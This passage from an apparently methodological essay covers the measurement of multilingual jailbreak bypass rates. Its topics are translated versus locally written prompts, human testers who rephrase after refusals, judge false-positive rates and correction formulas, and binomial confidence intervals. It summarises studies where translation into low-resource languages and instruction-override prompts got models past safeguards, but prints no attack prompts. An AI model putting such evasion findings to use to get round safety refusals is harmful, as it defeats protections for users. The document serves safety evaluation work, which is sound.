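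*How I Aligned Your Model*, from October 2026, contains a more controlled test with different results. The researchers had a language model replace the harmful phrases in each request with labelled blanks, translate the rest, and fill the blanks either with generic terms or, in the localised version, with real local groups, events and institutions. They compared the two versions' bypass rates in each language for seven models. Across 58 languages, localising HarmBench requests clearly lowered the rates for five of the models. GPT-OSS-20B's average barely changed, and Apertus-8B's rose from 10.1% to 12.4%. With WildGuardMix requests in 43 languages, rates fell for six models and hardly changed for the other. Most of the falls were smaller than three percentage points, but Apertus-70B's rate on HarmBench requests dropped from 13.1% to 5.9%.

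This test paired languages rather than individual prompts. Local names fit some requests better than others, so the localised and translated prompts may have covered different mixes of requests. A follow-up with two models in 12 languages compared the same requests and kept the wording otherwise the same. Apertus-8B's bypass rate was 11.2% with generic terms and 13.1% with local names, while Olmo-3.1-32B's was 14.0% and 13.3%. Local names therefore made little difference to the bypass rate, but they did affect which requests succeeded. Of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of term, fewer than half succeeded with both.

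There is some evidence from models' internal activations that the effect of adapting prompts varies. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili correct machine translations and then write a local version of each prompt. They measured how strongly each version activated the internal pattern that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English, and did not count bypasses. The local versions generally activated this pattern less in Hausa and Twi, but in one model, Qwen2.5, they activated it more in Amharic. Researchers therefore can't assume that adapting prompts will raise or lower the bypass rate.

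Prompts written from scratch by native speakers don't start from English, but the people who write them are only a sample of the language's speakers. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark of 12,000 prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries. About two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt, so the benchmark's results may not hold for Arabic speakers elsewhere.

### Marx and Dunaiski's study of four African languages

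Marx and Dunaiski published their study of Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu in May 2026. They started with 314 single requests from Deng and colleagues' collection and 537 multi-turn conversations from another. They put both through Google Translate, translated the results back into English, and scored how well these matched the originals. They used three scores: BLEU, which counts exact overlaps in wording, and METEOR and BERTScore, which give credit for synonyms and similar meaning. They kept a prompt only if it scored more than one standard deviation above its language's average on all three. This left 47 of the 314 single requests (15%) and 55 of the 537 conversations (10%).

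The filter was meant to stop bad translations from distorting the results, but it also narrowed the population to requests that Google Translate handles unusually well, which are probably plainer and less idiomatic than the rest. It did not make translation quality equal across languages, because each language had its own threshold. For conversations, the BLEU threshold ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. Correcting the poor translations by hand would have kept the original population.

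On single requests, only DeepSeek had a bypass rate above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. These percentages fit 8 and 6 bypasses in 46 answers. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found a bypass rate in Swahili of 7.9% (25 out of 315) on plain requests and 83.49% on prompts with the added English instruction. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become much less effective, but they compare their low rates with the 83.49%, so the comparison is not evidence of a large fall.

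For the conversations, Marx and Dunaiski compared automated and human testing. The automated tests sent the translated turns in a fixed order to seven models. The human testers were native speakers who also spoke English. They improved the opening prompt and then adapted their messages to the answers of three of the models.

| Language | Automated | Human testers | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
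| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the increases in isiZulu and isiXhosa to better translation. However, English needed no translation, and its rate rose by more. The human testers' freedom to adapt, or the smaller set of models, could account for the whole increase in the other two languages.

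Individual testers also differed widely. In isiZulu, their bypass rates ranged from 29% to 79%, which fits 7 of 24 conversations for one tester and 26 of 33 for another. That 50-point spread is almost twice the 26-point gap between the English and isiZulu averages. In isiXhosa, the range was 37% to 74%. Some of this variation may come from chance or from differences in the conversations each person attempted, but with three testers per language, one unusually skilled person can shift the average a lot. Swahili had only one tester, so the effect of the language cannot be separated from that of the tester.

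### The correlation of 0.92

Marx and Dunaiski's main evidence that translation quality matters is a correlation of 0.92 between BLEU scores and bypass rates in the automated conversations. They don't state how many data points they used. They probably used one average per language, which would mean four points, because a yes-or-no outcome for each conversation would rarely correlate so strongly with a continuous score. Recomputing the correlation from the four published averages gives 0.87, and rounding in the BLEU scores may explain part of the difference.

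Four points are very few for a correlation. If two unrelated quantities each follow a normal distribution, samples of four will show a correlation of 0.92 or stronger, positive or negative, 8% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.35 to almost 1. Another explanation fits just as well. The models may have understood Afrikaans and Swahili better than isiZulu and isiXhosa, however good the translations were. The same four bypass rates have a correlation of 0.96 with each language's share of Common Crawl, the usual proxy for training data.

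Zhang and colleagues found weak correlations in the opposite direction across individual prompts, where better translations went with slightly safer answers. Both results can be right, because a correlation between group averages can be much stronger than the correlation between individuals, or even have the opposite sign. Epidemiologists call the mistake of inferring one from the other the ecological fallacy.

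### Known successes and testers who adapt

All 537 conversations in Marx and Dunaiski's second collection had already produced harmful answers in English. A collection of successful jailbreaks can show that an attack still works on a new model or in a new language, but not how often harmful requests in general succeed, because it leaves out the requests that failed. A medical case series, in which every patient has the disease, has the same limitation. It can show that a disease exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is.

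It also inflates bypass rates in English relative to other languages, because people developed these conversations in English and kept the ones that worked. This is the reverse of the bias that arises when researchers keep only the requests that a model refused in English. A milder form of the bias towards English bypasses may affect the 343 locally authored prompts in *TukaBench*. These were written in English, and the researchers removed those that GPT-5.2 trivially refused before having the rest translated. That favours English wordings that get past safeguards, which may partly explain why Claude and DeepSeek failed more often in English on this set.

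Testers who change their wording after each refusal provide another kind of evidence. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, they could send up to ten messages and stopped as soon as they judged an answer harmful. The resulting rate shows how often those particular people succeeded within that limit, which is useful for judging the threat from a determined attacker. To compare languages this way, researchers could have the same bilingual testers work in both languages, with requests assigned to languages at random, the same limit on messages, and someone else labelling the answers.

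### A recommended design

The main sample should come from one defined list of harmful requests. Before seeing any model's answers, the researcher removes near-duplicates, divides the list by harm category, draws prompts at random from each category and fixes the category weights. Every language gets the same prompts, which allows a paired analysis that compares outcomes prompt by prompt.

Machine translation is a reasonable first draft, but native speakers should review it and correct poor translations rather than discard them. The annotators for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, checked translations for accuracy, unnatural phrasing, and changes in whether a prompt was safe or unsafe. If a request makes no sense in one language, the researcher should drop it from all of them and report how many requests were dropped.

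A separate sample should come from several native speakers writing in their own language. They should represent different regions and backgrounds and cover the same harm categories as the main list. They should not see the English prompts, a precaution that Akinode and colleagues also took to stop their writers from copying the style. Nobody should filter the prompts by whether a model refuses them. Researchers can then translate these prompts into English to compare the two languages on local requests as well.

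The two samples estimate different things, so their results should stay separate. If a model has a higher bypass rate in Yoruba than in English on both, the gap does not depend on where the requests came from. If the gap appears only on the translated list, it may be because the model learned to refuse the public English prompts. If it appears only on the native prompts, the safeguards may be missing harms expressed differently in Yoruba.

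## Checking whether judges and translations err more in some languages

Researchers calculate bypass rates from a judge's labels, and some of those labels are wrong even when the prompts are well chosen. If the judge makes more mistakes in one language than in another, the comparison can show a gap that has nothing to do with the model's safeguards. Translation errors can also produce such a gap.

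### How judge errors change an observed rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real bypasses that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. "Safe" here means any response that is not a bypass, including a garbled one. If the true bypass rate is α, correct flags make up TPR × α of all responses and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − α). Adding them gives:

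observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose a model's true bypass rate is 2% in both English and another language. The judge catches 90% of bypasses in both, but its FPR is 1% in English and 6% in the other language. For 1,000 responses in each, the expected numbers are:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Real bypasses | 20 | 20 |
| Real bypasses flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Safe responses | 980 | 980 |
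| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 9.8 | 58.8 |
| Observed rate | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The model is equally safe in both languages, but it appears almost three times as likely to give harmful help in the second language, where about three-quarters of the flagged responses are false alarms.

Testing more prompts doesn't correct labeling errors. With 5,000 requests per language, the observed rates would settle close to 2.8% and 7.7%, and their confidence intervals would be narrow enough to exclude the true rate of 2%. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance in the sample of responses, but it is calculated as if every label were correct.

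When bypasses are rare, false alarms distort the observed bypass rate more than misses do, because there are many more safe responses to misclassify. If the judge in the example caught only 60% of English bypasses, the observed rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points, whereas raising its FPR from 1% to 6% would add 4.9 points.

Epidemiologists use the term differential misclassification when a test errs at different rates in the groups being compared. This problem can create a gap, hide one or reverse it. Equal error rates are less harmful, but they usually shrink a real gap. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3% in both languages, true rates of 4% and 12% would be measured as 6.5% and 13.4%, and the rate ratio would fall from 3 to 2.1. With an FPR of zero, the ratio would stay at 3 as long as the judge missed the same share of bypasses in each language.

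### Why high overall accuracy is not enough

A judge can agree with human labels equally often in two languages and still make very different errors in each, because overall accuracy counts missed bypasses and false alarms together. Suppose again that the true bypass rate is 2% in both languages. In one, the judge catches every bypass and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. In the other, it labels every response safe. Its accuracy is about 98% in both languages, but the observed bypass rates are about 4% and 0%.

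Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with more bypasses. Two models each have a true bypass rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%.

Crayton (2026) looked for this problem in an experiment on follow-up messages, reported in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer's labels matched those of a separate model rater on 92.4% of a balanced sample of 288 answers. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) after one type of message to 33.3% (7 of 21) without any follow-up. Those counts are small, and Crayton found no statistically significant difference between the false positive rates.

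A direct check on 300 matched cases is more convincing. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims after a message expressing confidence in the model than after a neutral one, while the rater found only 2.3 points more. The scorer's gap was therefore 7.0 points larger (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Both are automated, so this difference measures the scorer's disagreement with a better-regarded rater and may not equal the scorer's true error.

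### How consistent model judges are across languages

Some checks of model judges are reassuring. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in Indian languages, agreement between model and human labels of safe or unsafe was similar in Hindi (kappa 0.84), Bengali (0.84) and Marathi (0.81). Nawal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of one native speaker per language, using 400 responses in each. The scores matched exactly for 85% of responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. A weighted kappa, which accounts for how far apart the two scores were, was about the same in all three languages (0.72 to 0.75). Zhang and colleagues also found close agreement between their judge and human labels.

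None of these agreement figures separates misses from false alarms. The evidence is also weaker for languages with less training data, for which Nawal and colleagues compared labels on the original responses with labels on machine translations into English. The labels agreed for 72.4% to 94.7% of responses. This shows how much translation can affect the labels, but not which label was right when they differed.

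Small disagreements between judges can have a large effect on the ratio between two languages' bypass rates. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the same responses from a small Llama model in ten languages. The judges' total numbers of unsafe labels differed by less than 2% of all responses. GPT-4o flagged 9 responses in English and 34 in Korean, while Claude flagged 8 and 49. The Korean bypass rate was therefore 3.8 times the English rate according to GPT-4o and 6.1 times according to Claude. In Thai, each judge flagged 32 responses.

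Another approach is to translate a response and see whether the judge changes its verdict. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six model judges this way in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They translated English requests and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. For 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms, each judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 85% to 97% of the time.

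Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most of the responses were refusals or standard warnings. If a judge labels nearly everything safe, its labels will mostly match across languages even if its few "unsafe" labels fall on different responses in each language. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. The judge with the lowest alpha, Command-A, had 95% raw agreement. In a study with a handful of bypasses, the result depends entirely on those few "unsafe" labels.

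A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can give the same wrong answer in every language. The translation test can find inconsistent judges, but only people who read the language can establish the judge's TPR and FPR.

### The joint testing exercise

Government AI institutes have compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues published the results in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* in January 2026. The participants, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both now old models, in English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay and Telugu.

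The full set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The jailbreaking prompts mostly tried to override a model's earlier instructions. Some languages received only part of the set. The institutes used both human and machine translation, with checks by native speakers. For the main results, they ran each language once. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators then labelled the same responses.

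The published safety rates are based on the human labels. On average, 85.1% of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, and the institutes did not say which model was which. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The gaps depended heavily on the type of prompt. In French, the average gap from English was only about 1%, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse on the jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, jailbreaking prompts succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% against the other, compared with 26.3% and 23% in English. In the Korean tests, 98 jailbreaking attempts worked only in Korean and 29 only in English.

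The judge disagreed with the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English, disagreement was 5% or less.

These figures probably overstate the problem for bypass rates, because they seem to include disagreements about whether an acceptable response counted as a refusal. In French, the judge and annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time. The Japanese team published counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. The judge and annotators disagreed about refusal in 159 of the two models' 800 responses, but about acceptability in only 59.

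Those 59 disagreements all went the same way:

| Japanese responses | One model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 of 400 (20.3%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 11 of 400 (2.8%) |
| Judge's TPR | 41 of 81 (51%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Judge's FPR | 0 of 319 (0%) | 0 of 370 (0%) |

In Japanese, the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable responses and flagged no acceptable ones. If it caught more of the unacceptable responses in English, it could have hidden a real gap between the two languages. In Kiswahili, by contrast, annotators reported that the judge had flagged some acceptable responses. Across languages, disagreements most often arose from responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted.

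The human labels have weaknesses too. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have biased their labels towards the judge's and made its errors look rarer. Farsi and Telugu each had a single annotator. Different people labelled different languages, and French and English annotators reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright enforcement. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, but the rest may reflect differences between annotators.

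Models also often answered in the wrong language, and one answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A judge's error rate on responses to Telugu prompts may therefore mostly reflect how well it judges English, so researchers should measure that rate separately for each language the model answers in.

### Correcting the rate

If a researcher knows the judge's TPR and FPR, rearranging the earlier formula gives the true rate:

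corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. In the example above, it gives a bypass rate of 2% in both languages, from (2.8 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) in English and (7.7 − 6) ÷ (90 − 6) in the other.

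At low bypass rates, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated FPR because it subtracts two numbers of similar size. If the researcher estimated the FPR in the other language as 5% instead of 6%, the corrected rate would be 3.2%, while an estimate of 7% would give 0.8%.

When the estimated FPR exceeds the observed rate, the corrected rate is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one set of FPR estimates was based on only three labels and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a common remedy and replaces negative values with zero. But if the comparison language's rate becomes zero, the rate ratio can't be calculated.

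The correction also can't recover bypasses if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge flagged no failures in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the corrected rate was still zero or less. The formula becomes unreliable as the TPR approaches the FPR, because the judge is then little better than guessing.

### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

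The TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from hand-checked responses, so their uncertainty belongs in the confidence interval. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the observed rate among n responses, α is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-checked safe responses and bypasses. The margin of error for a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For the language with a 6% FPR, with 50 hand-checked bypasses, the margins are:

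| Responses tested | Safe responses hand-checked | Margin around the corrected rate of 2% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | ±6.1 |
| 5,000 | 100 | ±5.5 |
| 500 | 1,000 | ±3.3 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | ±1.9 |

With 100 safe responses checked, testing ten times as many prompts barely narrows the interval, while checking more safe responses narrows it much more. Checking more bypasses would make almost no difference here, because the formula multiplies the uncertainty in the TPR by α², which is 0.0004.

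For rates near zero, this simple margin can extend below zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add small numbers to the counts before calculating the interval, then cut it off at 0% and 100%. The bootstrap instead recalculates the corrected rate thousands of times from resampled data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes a version that also redraws the judge's error rates each time. In a small hand-checked sample, however, the judge may make no errors. Every redraw then has no errors either, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the FPR. The added counts in Lee and colleagues' method avoid this problem.

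If a researcher checked two languages separately, the variance of the difference between their corrected rates is the sum of the two rates' variances. With 500 responses and 100 hand-checked safe ones in each language, the corrected difference in the example is zero, plus or minus about 6.7 points. The correction removes the false gap, but the languages could still differ by as much as 6 points in either direction.

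Crayton had the same difficulty. A correction based on 48 checked answers for each type of message gave one difference as 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labels from the better-regarded rater on all 300 matched cases gave it as 7.0 points, with a much narrower interval from 2.1 to 11.8. For a small study, having people label every response is often better than correcting a model judge.

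### Choosing responses to check by hand

A small sample without errors is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. If a judge's FPR were 10%, the chance of finding no errors in 30 safe responses would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. A sample of 30 without errors is therefore still compatible with an FPR of about 10%. A judge with that FPR would wrongly flag seven or eight of 75 safe responses, about as many responses as the judge in Gaikwad's study flagged in most of the non-English languages. To rule out an FPR above 1% with the same confidence, a researcher would need about 300 safe responses without an error in each language.

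A sample from English can't show how often the judge errs in other languages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of checks assumes that the judge errs equally wherever it is applied. That assumption may not hold across languages. The sample should also be random, because difficult cases help to find a judge's weaknesses but misrepresent its usual performance. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's flags after a neutral message were correct in a sample weighted towards difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced one.

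When bypasses are rare, people can read fewer responses by checking every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. In the example, the judge would flag about 14 of 500 responses in English and 38 of 500 in the other language. Reading those 52 responses would show about nine real bypasses in each language, which would remove the false gap.

Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal bypasses that the judge missed, so a random sample of unflagged responses is still needed. If a sample of 150 contains no bypasses, up to about 2% of all unflagged responses could still be bypasses, which is as large as the true rate in a study where 2% of responses are bypasses. The readers should not know the judge's verdict, and at least some should be bilingual and label responses in both languages, so that a stricter reader in one language doesn't create a new gap between the languages.

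### Errors in translation

Even a judge that makes no errors can't correct for a translated prompt that asks for something different. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues checked 945 translations of harmful prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, even though native-speaking translators had worked on the collection. In one severe case, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it. A harmless answer about warming a car would still lower the bypass rate.

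Translation can also make a harmful request look innocent. In the joint testing exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a more neutral word meaning "copy". A model might answer the softer request but refuse a Malay speaker who used the word for "forge", in which case the bypass would result from the translator's choice of word.

At low bypass rates, softened requests can distort the result more than garbled ones. Suppose the true rate is 4% and translation garbles or softens 5 of every 100 requests. If all five are garbled into harmless requests, the expected rate falls only to 3.8%. If all five are softened enough that the model no longer refuses them but still gives harmful answers, it rises to 8.8%.

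Back-translation, which Marx and Dunaiski used to filter their prompts, takes little work and can catch missing phrases or a changed subject. However, it can raise false alarms when a good translation comes back badly, which is more likely in languages that the translation program handles poorly. It can also miss real errors. In another Malay prompt from the joint exercise, the English word "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it was not an English word. Back-translation would probably turn "Helo" back into "Hello" and miss the error. It can miss changes in tone or formality in the same way.

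A bilingual reader should therefore compare the prompts without knowing how the model answered. Researchers can then repeat the analysis using only the translations that passed. Nawal and colleagues did this with models as reviewers. On average, the share of harmful requests for which their ten models fetched a web page was 27.5 percentage points higher in Igbo than in English. With only the translations that passed the strictest check, the gap was 23.3 points (95% interval 20.2 to 26.3). Bad translations may explain a little of the original gap, but most of it remained.

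## Putting an interval around one language's rate

Even when every translation and label is correct, a bypass rate from a few dozen requests is uncertain, because another sample of requests would have given a different rate. In Gaikwad's six-language experiment, none of the 75 English requests led to a bypass, but the true English rate could still be above zero. A model with a true rate of 1% would get through 75 requests without a bypass 47% of the time (0.99^75), and one with a true rate of 3% would do so 10% of the time. A sensible interval should include rates like these, but the best-known formula leaves them out.

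### The textbook interval

Most introductory textbooks teach an interval of the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For x bypasses in n requests, with p̂ = x/n as the observed rate, it is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The standard error describes how much the observed rate typically varies from sample to sample, and the formula estimates it from the observed rate itself. If p̂ is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that the model never fails in English, whether the sample contained 75 harmless answers or only five.

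With a few bypasses, the interval has some width but can include negative rates, which are impossible. For 2 bypasses in 75 requests, it runs from −1.0% to 6.3%. The formula assumes that observed rates follow a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate. This is a poor approximation when the true rate is near zero, because observed rates can't fall below zero.

### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

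E. B. Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but it calculates the standard error from p instead of p̂. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

With no bypasses, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 75 requests, the upper limit is 3.84/78.84, or 4.9%.

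The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain x bypasses or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain x or more. With no bypasses, the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 4.8% for 75 requests. For other counts, software finds the limits from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

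lower limit = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1)
upper limit = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

Here B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing which rates seemed plausible before the test. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior after x bypasses in n requests is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so a and b act like counts of bypasses and non-bypasses from an earlier test. The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval, and given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. For a confidence interval, the 95% describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many studies.

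Researchers who don't want to build in strong beliefs commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0% and 100%.

The table compares the methods on the 75 English requests and on the 25 contextual requests in Swahili, six of which led to a bypass:

| 95% interval | 0 of 75 | 6 of 25 |
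|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 7.3% to 40.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 4.9% | 11.5% to 43.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 4.8% | 9.4% to 45.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 4.7% | 11.6% to 43.6% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 3.3% | 10.7% to 42.9% |

All the methods except the textbook and Jeffreys intervals give an upper limit of nearly 5% for the true English rate. Under the uniform prior, the lower limit is 0.03% rather than zero only because the method cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior, so it is not evidence that bypasses occur in English. For Swahili, every interval is more than 30 percentage points wide, so the choice of formula matters much less than the shortage of data.

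### The rule of three

When a test finds no bypasses, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives an approximate upper limit without any software. For 75 requests, the limit is 4%. The rule comes from finding the true rate at which a sample would contain no bypasses only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The exact answer for 75 requests is 3.9%. These figures are lower than most upper limits in the table because the rule leaves a 5% chance of error at the upper end, whereas a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. Dividing 3.7 rather than 3 by n gives the two-sided limit, which is again 4.9%.

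Statisticians usually credit the rule to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule is probably older, however. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

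Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example concerns a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. Even if both agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. A run of harmless answers in one language can be equally uninformative if bypasses are rare in every language.

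Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, used the same example to show how much a Bayesian limit depends on the prior when there are no events. Symmetrical priors meant to add little information gave upper limits from almost 0% to 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gave 0.11%. They prefer a prior that reflects real knowledge, partly because the uniform prior gives even odds that the risk is above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. But a reader who doesn't share the informative prior has little reason to accept the 0.11% limit.

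They also warn against using a cautious upper limit as if it were the best estimate. The newborn daughter of one of the researchers tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false positive rate, and 5.3% when they used the average of a posterior distribution, so the cautious choice made the disorder look less likely. The same can happen when comparing languages. If a researcher used a cautious 4% as the English bypass rate, Swahili's overall rate of 10.7% would be only 2.7 times as high, making the gap look smaller.

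For very small samples, 3/n is slightly too high. Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, in the *Comments and Replies* on that article. For 25 requests, the exact value is 11.3%; the original rule gives 12% and Browne's gives 11.2%.

### Measuring coverage by simulation

Suppose the true bypass rate is 4% and each study uses 50 requests. A computer generates 50 random outcomes, each with a 4% chance of being a bypass, and counts the bypasses. It then calculates an interval from that count alone and records whether it contains 4%. After thousands of repetitions, the share of intervals that contain 4% is the interval method's coverage at that rate and sample size.

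This case is simple enough to calculate exactly. Each count from 0 to 50 has a known probability, so the coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain 4%:

| Method | Counts whose intervals contain 4% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 to 6 | 86.7% |
| Wilson | 0 to 4 | 95.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0 to 4 | 95.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 5 | 98.6% |

Nearly all of the textbook method's failures come from the 13% of samples with no bypasses, for which it gives an interval of zero width.

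Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran a much broader simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which the textbook interval relies on). They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. They repeated this with five random seeds and compared the textbook, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals.

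The textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also had poor coverage in small samples, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% even in small samples, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

The textbook interval does worse than its 92.5% average coverage when the bypass rate is low. That average is over all the true rates in the simulation, only about a tenth of which were below 10%. With 100 requests and a true rate of 2%, the interval contains the true rate 86.6% of the time. The simulation also favoured the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues instead clustered the true rates around values such as 17%, the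 Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded quickly with more data.

### Why coverage jumps up and down

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the textbook interval's coverage oscillates as a study grows, rather than improving steadily. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% with 591 observations and then drops to 79.2% with 592. Coverage can also change sharply with the true rate. With 100 observations, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%.

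The drop happens because counts are whole numbers. With one event in 591 observations, the textbook interval extends up to 0.5006%, just far enough to contain the true rate. With one event in 592 observations, it extends only to 0.4997%, so the intervals from all samples with exactly one event, about 15% of the total, now miss the true rate.

These results are compatible with Bowyer and colleagues' finding, because averaging over many true rates smooths out the oscillations. But a researcher studying one language has one true rate and one sample size, and could be at a low point without knowing it. Common rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected events, don't prevent this.

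The coverage of the better intervals also oscillates, though usually less. Wilson's coverage dips sharply at very low rates. With 75 requests and a true rate of about 0.23%, it is only 84%, because the interval for a single bypass starts at 0.24%, just above the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval for a single bypass starts at 0.03%, so it includes the true rate. The Jeffreys interval has a similar dip to Wilson's because its upper limit for zero bypasses is too low. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing that limit with the Clopper–Pearson one, which would raise the upper limit for English from 3.3% to 4.8%.

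### Which interval to use

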